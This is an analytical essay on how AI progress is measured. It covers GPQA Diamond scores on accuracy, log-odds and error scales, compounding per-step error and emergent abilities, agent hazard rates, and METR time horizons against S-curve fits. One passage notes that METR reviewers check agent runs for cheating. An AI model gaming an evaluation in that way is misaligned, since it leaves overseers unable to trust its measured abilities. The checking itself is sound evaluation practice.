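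### Mollick's charts and the critique

In *The Shape of the Thing* (March 2026), Ethan Mollick argued that AI abilities were improving exponentially. (Marcus had disputed a similar claim by Mollick in 2024.) Mollick pointed to METR's time horizons and added that most graphs of AI ability had the same curve. The post charted scores on four tests as examples, with an exponential curve fitted to each. On GPQA Diamond, the best models had reached 94%. Mollick saw few signs of a slowdown, at least until models reached the maximum score.

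*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a post on the Substack blog splained, replied that the charts were evidence against the claim. All four tests have a maximum score of 100%, which an exponential curve must eventually exceed. Mollick's curve for GPQA Diamond had reached 100% by the end of 2025, and the chart drew it flat from there. The curve also lay above the scores of all eight of the latest models, and a long run of points on one side of a fitted curve suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. The critic thought that a straight line would fit better, and that a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at 100%, would fit better still.

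These objections are sound. The record score rose by a factor of 1.94 in the 13 months after GPQA's release in November 2023. At that rate it would have passed 100% by about June 2025.

The critic then argued that, because logistic growth ends in a plateau, the GPQA Diamond chart was evidence of "logistic, slowing improvement". Mollick had conceded in a post on X that the growth was "technically" logistic.

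### Why an S-curve does not imply slowing progress

Suppose that accuracy p follows a logistic curve over time t, starting from a chance level c:

p(t) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a + bt))).

Here a sets the starting point and b the speed. Subtracting c from both sides gives the share of questions answered correctly beyond guessing, and subtracting both sides from 1 gives the share missed. Dividing one by the other leaves

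(p − c) / (1 − p) = e^(a + bt), so ln((p − c) / (1 − p)) = a + bt.

The left side of the last equation is the log-odds corrected for chance, and the right side is a straight line. Saying that accuracy follows a logistic curve is therefore the same as saying that progress is steady in log-odds.

The odds themselves grow exponentially along such a curve, as they do for a chess program whose Elo rating rises steadily. So Mollick's word would be right for the odds, the critic's for the accuracy, and "steady" for the log-odds, all based on the same data.

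The critic argued that if a score is meaningful, its ceiling must be too. Log-odds respect that ceiling, since they can rise without limit while accuracy stays below 100%. (Analysts have also fitted S-curves to time horizons, but those have no fixed maximum, so there the levelling off is a forecast.)

Only scores that fall below the logistic curve, rather than a good fit to it, would be evidence that progress slowed in log-odds. The critic's check for a run of points on one side of the curve is a reasonable way to find out. But other S-shaped curves could fit a few points about as well.

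### The record since 2023

The table shows the best published score for a released model near the end of each year, plus the latest record. The GPT-4 score comes from *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, and the o1 score from Wizwand's *Question Answering on GPQA Diamond (Pass@1)*. The later scores come from There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Date | Model | Accuracy | Accuracy corrected for chance | Corrected odds |
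|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39.0% | 18.7% | 0.23 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 75.7% | 67.6% | 2.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% | 90.9% | 10.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 94.7% | 17.8 |

Converted to yearly rates, the corrected scores give these gains:

| Scale | 2023–2024 | 2024–2025 | 2025–2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in points | 45 | 23 | 5 | Slowing |
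| Log-odds | 2.04 | 1.57 | 0.76 | Slowing |
| Log error | 0.85 | 1.27 | 0.71 | Speeding up, then slowing |
| Odds | 1.7 | 7.9 | 10.3 | Speeding up |

Taken at face value, the log-odds figures support the critic's conclusion, but the S-curve argument does not. Progress slowed on the log-odds scale too, so record scores are now below the logistic curve projected from the early ones.

The first part of that slowdown is doubtful. The gain fell by 0.47 between the first two periods, but with only 198 questions, the standard error of that change is about 0.54 if the errors in the three scores are independent. The drop also depends on the correction for chance, which stretches differences between scores near the guessing level, and GPT-4 was only 14 points above that level. Without the correction, log-odds rose at a nearly constant rate, by 1.46 a year and then 1.48.

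With three or four more correct answers, the slowdown in 2026 would have been steady progress. A score of 93.2% means 13 or 14 wrong answers, and 96.0% means about eight. To keep up the previous year's pace in log-odds, GPT-6 Astra would have needed 97.8%, or between four and five wrong answers.

Differences between testers are another source of error. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on this test with its own runs and found that most agreed closely, but even small differences affect the trend. Google DeepMind gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.4%, while Artificial Analysis's *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) gives it 84%. For GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis's *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 96.3%, slightly above OpenAI's figure. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, log-odds rose by 1.10 a year on the developers' scores and by 1.32 on Artificial Analysis's.

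Some differences are much larger. There's An AI For That lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3%, but *The Metanym Game* (2026) reports 80.8% from its own run, which counted void answers as wrong. The way refusals are scored can change the result even more. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

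### Faulty questions and the last year

A few faulty questions could also account for the apparent slowdown in 2026. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues hired 20 experts, 17 of them with doctorates, to check worked solutions to the GPQA Diamond questions. They marked seven questions as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the original authors. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's validators had already expressed doubt.

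The ceiling is 96.5% if a perfect test-taker loses the point on all seven questions, and 97.3% if they guess at random on them. The next table gives the yearly gains, with errors measured from the assumed ceiling and still corrected for chance.

| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds, 2023–2024 | Log-odds, 2024–2025 | Log-odds, 2025–2026 | Log error, 2024–2025 | Log error, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
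| 100% | 2.04 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 98% | 2.09 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 1.54 | 1.17 |
| 97.3% | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| 96.5% | 2.13 | 2.15 | 2.65 | 1.85 | 2.60 |

With the lowest ceiling, log-odds progress was steady for two years and then sped up. With a ceiling of 97.3%, it slowed mildly.

If the lowest ceiling is right, GPT-6 Astra missed only about one of the 191 sound questions. That is less far-fetched than the similar result for o3 on MMLU, since OpenAI reports that Astra also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But the experts who disputed the other seven questions may have been wrong about some of them, and a model can match a faulty answer key by luck or memory. The result is also very unstable this close to the ceiling. Replacing OpenAI's score of 96.0% with Artificial Analysis's 96.3% raises the last gain in log-odds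 from 2.65 a year to about 4.0.

Memorisation could distort the earlier gains too. *The Metanym Game* notes that GPQA is public and that newer, larger models may have had more exposure to it in training, which would exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next.

More data from this test is unlikely to show which reading is right. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) says the company no longer runs the test on new models. The six models in OpenAI's September comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, a spread of about seven questions.

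### The other three tests

Mollick's other charts had five, nine and seven points, too few to distinguish an exponential from most other rising curves.

In GDPval, the test with five, industry experts compare AI work with that of experienced professionals. An exponential curve fitted the scores closely but was due to pass 100% around 21 April 2026, and AI cannot match or beat the professionals more than 100% of the time. The critic also saw a slowdown because GPT-5.4 gained only 12 points over GPT-5.2, less than any earlier step. But those two models came out less than three months apart, so the pace may not have fallen. Artificial Analysis now uses blind comparisons between pairs of answers to give models Elo ratings on GDPval tasks, and these ratings have no fixed maximum.

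No model on Mollick's chart had reached 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, the test with nine points, so the ceiling was not yet limiting scores. The critic estimated that scores doubled about every eight months but thought a straight line would fit about as well.

Later scores rule out that doubling rate, at least for models allowed to use tools such as web search. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a score of 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the best score in OpenAI's September table is 65.0%, for Claude Fable 5.1. Doubling every eight months would have brought the score to almost 100% by September. The actual gain of 0.3 points is close to zero on every scale in this comparison, so changing the scale would not make the scores fit the trend. The scores alone do not show whether the models have stopped improving or faulty questions are limiting their scores.

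Mollick's chart showed seven models on Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of 20 types of logic puzzle. The oldest was apparently left out of the fit because it scored zero. The first four models, released over several years, all scored below 10%. Scores then rose sharply within a month, with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and more modestly with GPT-5.4. The critic read this as another S-curve.

The flat early stretch may include considerable progress in log-odds, since a rise from 1% to 8% is as large on that scale as one from 8% to 43%. Part of the later jump may reflect higher spending. On the test's own leaderboard, GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-5.1 cost $0.28 at a medium one.

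## Accuracy per step and success on whole tasks

The scores on GPQA Diamond and the other tests above count single questions. Useful work often takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil all of it. Suppose that a system gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened at the other steps. It then completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n. Setting p^n = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

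n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 100-step task | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

When accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, success on a 100-step task rises by 54 percentage points, and the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate grows tenfold. One group of researchers used this relation to argue that apparent leaps in ability were gradual improvements, and another used it to argue that an apparent slowdown could hide exponential growth.

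When p is close to 1, −ln(p) is almost equal to the error rate, 1−p, so n is roughly 0.69/(1−p). Achievable length is therefore roughly proportional to the reciprocal of the error rate, the scale that favoured late gains most on ImageNet and MMLU. The logarithm of achievable length is roughly a constant minus the logarithm of the error rate. If the test questions resemble the steps of a long task, this is a reason to prefer the reciprocal scale when long tasks are what matters.

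### Sudden jumps as models grow

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On a typical chart, scores stay near zero or chance level over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. Because the horizontal axis shows size rather than time, the debate about such jumps is about what happens when developers build larger models, not whether AI progress sped up from one year to the next.

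In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The steps here are tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. They assumed that the model's average loss per token, a measure of its prediction error, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability of a correct token is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, the expected score is that probability raised to the power L.

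If accuracy per token on a five-token answer rises from 30% to 50, 70 and then 90%, the expected number of wrong tokens falls by one each time, from 3.5 to 0.5. The share of entirely correct answers rises from 0.2% to 3, 17 and 59%, so steady progress per token looks like sudden acceleration on whole answers. Under the curvature rule, the threshold for this change of scale is (L−1)/p, where L is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the accuracy per token. This is positive for any answer longer than one token, so all-or-nothing scoring can create an apparent speed-up but can't hide a real one.

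Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. For answers of four or five digits, the share that were exactly correct jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly.

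They also generated more test questions, because a small test cannot measure a very low success rate. With more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts. But four models are limited evidence for the shape of a curve, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

Their second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a hand-annotated list of claimed emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics. One counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the target text, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. That percentage would be stronger evidence if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that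 use those two metrics. The researchers also rescored the public outputs of Google's LaMDA models using the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild CIFAR-100 pictures improved smoothly in average squared error, but appeared to gain an ability suddenly when scored by the share of pictures with an error below a cutoff such as 0.003. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when scored on whether they labelled every image in a set correctly.

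Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent, and did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities. They wrote that the best metric depends on what people want. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for four correct digits out of five, so the jump in exact answers can matter in practice even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

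### What later research found

The warning about metrics has lasted. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the metric the first thing to check in any claim of emergence, and considers the claim stronger if it still holds under a different metric, as some claims have.

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared each model's test scores with its average loss on the training text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which included MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and a Chinese exam test, the researchers also tried the Brier score and the probability given to the correct answer, and the threshold remained. Compounding over tokens does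 not explain this result, because a multiple-choice answer is a single choice. The researchers did not report the same check for the mathematics problems, where compounding could have a larger effect because the answers are longer.

A follow-up by some of the original researchers also found limits to smooth metrics. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) covered five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On the science test ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers counted only the probability shared among the listed options. A model's choice depends on how much probability it gives to particular wrong options, which can fluctuate as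 models grow. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of different random seeds. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add longer numbers than those in training and one that mostly could not. The split remained under a continuous measure of error. A chart with one run per size can therefore show a real jump, even though the probability of a successful run rises gradually with size. The researchers found a similar split on MMLU when they reset the upper layer of a small language model 80 times and retrained it.

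Compounding explains the arithmetic results well, but jumps do not always disappear under a continuous metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still reports breaks that occur together in several continuous measures.

### Shrinking gains per step and growing task length

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to make the opposite kind of argument. It starts from the worry that ever larger investments in AI are buying ever smaller improvements on short tests. It argues that these small improvements may be worth a great deal if a system's economic value depends on the length of the tasks it can finish.

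Suppose the length of task that a model completes with 50% success doubles repeatedly, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The accuracy per step required for these lengths is 50%, 70.7%, 84.1%, 91.7%, 95.8% and 97.9%. The gains in accuracy shrink from 20.7 percentage points to 2.1 while the length grows exponentially. Measured by the logarithm of the error rate per step, the gains are nearly constant after the first few doublings.

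This argument shows that slowing gains in accuracy per step are compatible with exponential growth in task length, but it is not a measured reversal. Sinha and colleagues worked backward from METR's finding that time horizons had doubled about every seven months, and had no record of accuracy per step for the same systems over the same period. The argument also requires accuracy to keep approaching 100%. If accuracy stopped at 99%, the achievable length would stop at 69 steps.

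The experiments tested how well models carry out a plan when they have everything they need. Each model received a dictionary that assigned values between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, it received one word and had to look up its value and add it to a running total. The first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

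All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than 15 turns before its success rate fell to 50%. If its accuracy had stayed at 99%, it would have reached 69 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns, with no clear sign of diminishing returns, though each family had at most four sizes. Like the GPT-3 experiments, these results compare models of different sizes, so they do not by themselves show faster progress over time.

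Models that reason before answering did far better. In another experiment, the researchers gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words. The table gives the results for four reasoning models and the accuracy per step implied by p^n = 0.8.

| Model | Steps with 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
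|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but their implied accuracies per step differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. A test like MMLU, with several percent of its questions flawed, could not reliably detect such a difference. The list lengths are rough because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 trials per leading model. A model can also add up a list in any order, so the task does not strictly have to be done one step at a time, but a version with matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel, gave similar results.

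### Errors that lead to more errors

The running-total experiment also showed that accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the conversation got longer and partly because earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

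With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at that point, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Greater size largely solved the problem of long conversations, but not the effect of earlier mistakes, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, even when every previous answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Hiding older turns also helped the models without reasoning, but asking models to check their own work did not solve the problem.

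More realistic tasks show some evidence of the same effect. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because which step was wrong is often a matter of opinion. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise found that the risk of failure grew during a task, and that some agents collapsed within 16 steps they had chosen themselves.

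The formula p^n can be extended to let the risk of failure change during a task. The probability of completing n steps becomes exp(−εn^k), where ε is approximately the chance of failing at the first step. If k is 1, the risk per step is constant and the result is almost the same as p^n. The risk rises during the task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1.

| Risk during the task | k | Steps with 50% success, ε = 1% | Steps with 50% success, ε = 0.5% | Growth factor |
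|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.6 | 1,170 | 3,713 | 3.2 |
| Stays constant | 1 | 69 | 139 | 2.0 |
| Rises | 1.5 | 17 | 27 | 1.6 |
| Rises faster | 2 | 8 | 12 | 1.4 |

When each error makes later errors more likely, a system completes far fewer steps than its early accuracy suggests, and halving the initial error rate ε less than doubles the length of task it can complete. The conclusion that this length grows exponentially still holds, though the growth is slower, as long as k does not change from one generation of models to the next. If ε halves every seven months, the length doubles every 7k months, or every 14 months when k is 2.

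Correcting errors can lengthen the tasks a system completes, even if its accuracy per step does not improve. If a system with 99% accuracy per step notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only a tenth of them remain, so it can complete roughly 690 steps instead of 69. Sinha and colleagues did not measure this effect, because they counted a task as failed after any mistake. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined failed attempts and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes markedly better than a version of GPT-4, which more often repeated actions that had not worked.

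### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The same relation can describe real software tasks if their length is measured in minutes of human working time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Its success rate then declines exponentially with the length of the task, and its 50% time horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

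This model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. If horizons double every seven months, agents reach a given task length with 99% reliability about four years after they reach it with 50%. Ord found that the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats a task's duration as the exponential of an Elo rating. This alternative also fits about as well, so a good fit does not prove that failures compound step by step.

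People did better on long tasks than they would have with a constant failure rate. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% at that length. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the data might mix people of different abilities.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted the more flexible formula, letting k vary, and estimated k at about 0.37 for humans and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. These values suggest that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. METR's results also suggest this. Its 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which corresponds to a k of about 0.6 to 0.8. A constant failure rate predicts a factor of 3.1.

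In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and withdrew the constant hazard rate. Ord noted that k had changed little as models improved, so the growth in horizons came from a lower risk of failure overall. The choice of formula still greatly affects horizon estimates at high reliability. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's.

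However, a declining curve does not show that risk declines within any particular task. Suppose every task has a constant risk per minute, but some kinds of task are riskier than others. Agents fail nearly all the long, risky tasks, so most of their successes on long tasks come from the safer kind. The average success rate then falls more slowly than a single exponential curve, as if the risk were declining. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves like METR's can never rule out a risk that rises within tasks.

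Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether the risk of failure is constant. If the risk is a constant λ per minute, two attempts at a task of t minutes both succeed with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt), or e^(−2λt). One attempt at a task twice as long with the same λ succeeds with the same probability, and the two probabilities stay equal when averaged over easy and hard tasks. If single attempts fall to that success rate at less than double the length, the risk rises as a task goes on.

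For leading models, Zhao's median estimates imply a matching length of about 1.3 times in METR's older data and 1.4 times in its newer data. In the older data, the 95% interval for each of the five leading models excluded a constant or falling risk. In the newer data, nine of ten intervals did so in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method assumes that long tasks are not inherently riskier per minute than short ones. If they are, the result could mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time, not that agents do worse as they work through a task.

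Researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart. Sinha's running-total task does this in an artificial setting, where the risk of error rose for models that answered without reasoning.

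## METR time horizons in minutes, log minutes and task difficulty

METR's success curves also produce a well-known trend line in AI. The time horizons of leading models, measured in minutes of human working time, have grown exponentially since 2019, so they rise in a nearly straight line when plotted in log minutes. Some critics argue that the growth in minutes is already levelling off. Others argue that neither a minute nor a doubling represents a fixed amount of ability.

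### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on its tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and resources as the AI agents. Most tasks get about four human attempts. METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours instead of two and a half. For 29% of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite, METR lacked valid human times and used an expert's estimate.

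Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. Task length measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

METR then runs each agent six times on every task and has reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original suite.) For each agent, METR fits the curve

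P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. The log-odds of success are β(ln h − ln t), so each doubling of task length lowers them by the same amount.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long, 24 minutes, then β is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.55. On this curve, the agent succeeds on 89% of ten-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

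The 50% success rate in METR's time horizon mostly reflects differences between tasks, and only partly chance variation between runs of the same task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all agents, when an agent ran the same task repeatedly, every run had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that a simple version of METR's curve would predict.

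In the last step, METR fits a straight line, ln h = a + bd, to the logarithms of the horizons h against release date d. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope b. METR therefore works with logarithms from averaging the human times through to fitting the final trend. The curve fitted for each agent gives ln h, and the horizon in minutes is the exponential of that number, just as ExpElo is the exponential of an Elo rating.

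The curvature rule gives a threshold of −1/h for taking the logarithm of a horizon h. This threshold is always negative, so switching from minutes to log minutes can turn a speed-up into steady progress or a slowdown, but never the reverse. Exponential growth is exactly at the threshold, so it becomes a straight line in log minutes.

### The current tasks and doubling times

The January 2026 suite combines HCAST, a set of varied software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems; RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research-engineering problems meant to take an expert about eight hours; and a set of very short software tasks. On both this suite and the smaller one before it, METR found that time horizons doubled about every 196 days over the long run, or grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. For the period since 2023, it estimated a doubling time of about 131 days, or growth by a factor of 6.9 a year.

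These tasks soon became too short to measure leading models well. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so it needed much longer ones. In early March, after correcting a mistake in its statistical fit, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this figure. She explained that the suite had few very long tasks, and that for most of them METR had guessed how long people would take instead of measuring it.

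The statistical method matters more now that so few hard tasks are left. METR (2026) reported that the March correction had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. A 20% cut from 15 hours to 12 removes three hours, which is longer than the horizon of any model before mid-2025. On the log scale, the same cut is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the recent pace.

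*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, gives the newest estimates. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and the exponential trend continued on some abilities. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and a horizon of about a work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. These two figures agree with METR's earlier ones, since 13 months of growth at that pace from METR's January estimate of 214 minutes for GPT-5 leads to about 44 hours.

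### An S-curve fitted in minutes

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that the data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

h(d) = C / (1 + e^(−k(d − d₀))).

Here C is the ceiling, k is the speed of growth and d₀ is the date of the inflection, when the curve starts to flatten. METR's original paper had put the inflection of such a curve far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

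Both errors are measured in squared minutes, so almost all of each error comes from the longest horizons. The table shows how much overestimating a horizon by a factor of two adds to the error.

| True horizon | Estimate | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 18 seconds | 0.02 | 1 |
| 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| 160 minutes | 320 minutes | 25,600 | 1 |

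When errors are squared in minutes, the same proportional error counts 1,600 times as much at 160 minutes, about the horizon of the strongest model in the data, as at 4 minutes. A mean squared error of 340 over the 15 models adds up to about 5,100 squared minutes, an amount that a 71-minute error on a single model would produce. Squaring also removes the sign of each error, so one cannot tell from the mean whether the exponential ran above the latest horizons, which would suggest a slowdown, or below them.

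A curve fitted in minutes can be badly wrong about older models with little effect on its total squared error. According to figures tdo (2025) posted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's horizons were about an hour and a half for o3 in April 2025 and an hour and 50 minutes for Grok 4 in July. An S-curve through the data would therefore have been at roughly 103 minutes on the date of the inflection. If it also passed through GPT-5's 137 minutes two months later, it would put GPT-4's horizon at less than two seconds, whereas METR had estimated 5.4 minutes. That miss adds 29 squared minutes to the total, less than missing GPT-5 by six minutes would. In log minutes, the same miss is almost eight doublings.

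The uncertainty in METR's time horizons is a reason to measure a fitted curve's errors in log minutes. The 95% intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 both run from about half the estimate to about double it, so the uncertainties are similar in log minutes but very different in minutes. Ordinary least squares, the usual method of fitting a curve, works best when the uncertainties are similar. The S-curve typically missed by only about five minutes, far less than the uncertainty about GPT-5 alone, so its close fit is weak evidence that it has the right shape. This argument is only about curve fitting and does not show that equal steps in log minutes are equal amounts of progress.

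The comparison of errors was also uneven because Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve by minimising squared error in minutes, whereas METR's line minimises squared error in log minutes. An exponential chosen in the same way as the S-curve would have had an error below 340, though perhaps still above 27. Ge and colleagues also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which could reproduce METR's curve almost exactly with one parameter set close to zero, but its error was 2,875 because they fitted it to the agents' successes and failures instead of to the horizons.

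Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison between models fitted in different ways unfair, point out that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it, and say that data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. They say they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile.

### The ceiling and the models that followed

An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. If its height there, in June 2025, was about 103 minutes, its ceiling is about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

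METR had already measured a horizon above the ceiling when the paper came out. In December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results, with a horizon of about five hours, but Ge and colleagues did not include that model. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Opus 4.6. Its corrected estimate for that model is 719 minutes (about 12 hours), three and a half times the ceiling.

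Part of that difference comes from the tasks. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the January suite, on which GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes. A proportional increase would raise the ceiling to about 322 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is still more than twice that, although the lower end of its interval, 318 minutes, is almost the same as the adjusted ceiling. The work-week horizons reported in November are more than seven times the adjusted ceiling.

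An S-curve in minutes also implies a slowdown on the log scale well before the inflection. The growth rate of ln h is k(1 − h/C), where h is the horizon and C is the ceiling, so it falls as soon as h starts to rise. It has halved by the inflection. At 160 minutes, with a ceiling of 206, it is down to 22% of its original value. The measured horizons did not slow down like this. They more than tripled on the same suite between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 six months later.

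This outcome supports METR's reason for rejecting S-curves, but it does not show that horizons will never level off. The early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential, so if growth has not yet slowed, small changes in the data can move the fitted ceiling a lot.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that was harder to refute. It treats a horizon as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason at length:

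h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

Both b and r follow S-curves over time, and r applies only to reasoning models. If one starts to improve quickly just as the other levels off, the product of b and r can look like a single exponential. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially before the first inflection point, grows at a declining rate until the last one, and then levels off. On this view, METR's straight line in log minutes comes from a series of separate breakthroughs, and anyone who extends it is assuming that more will follow.

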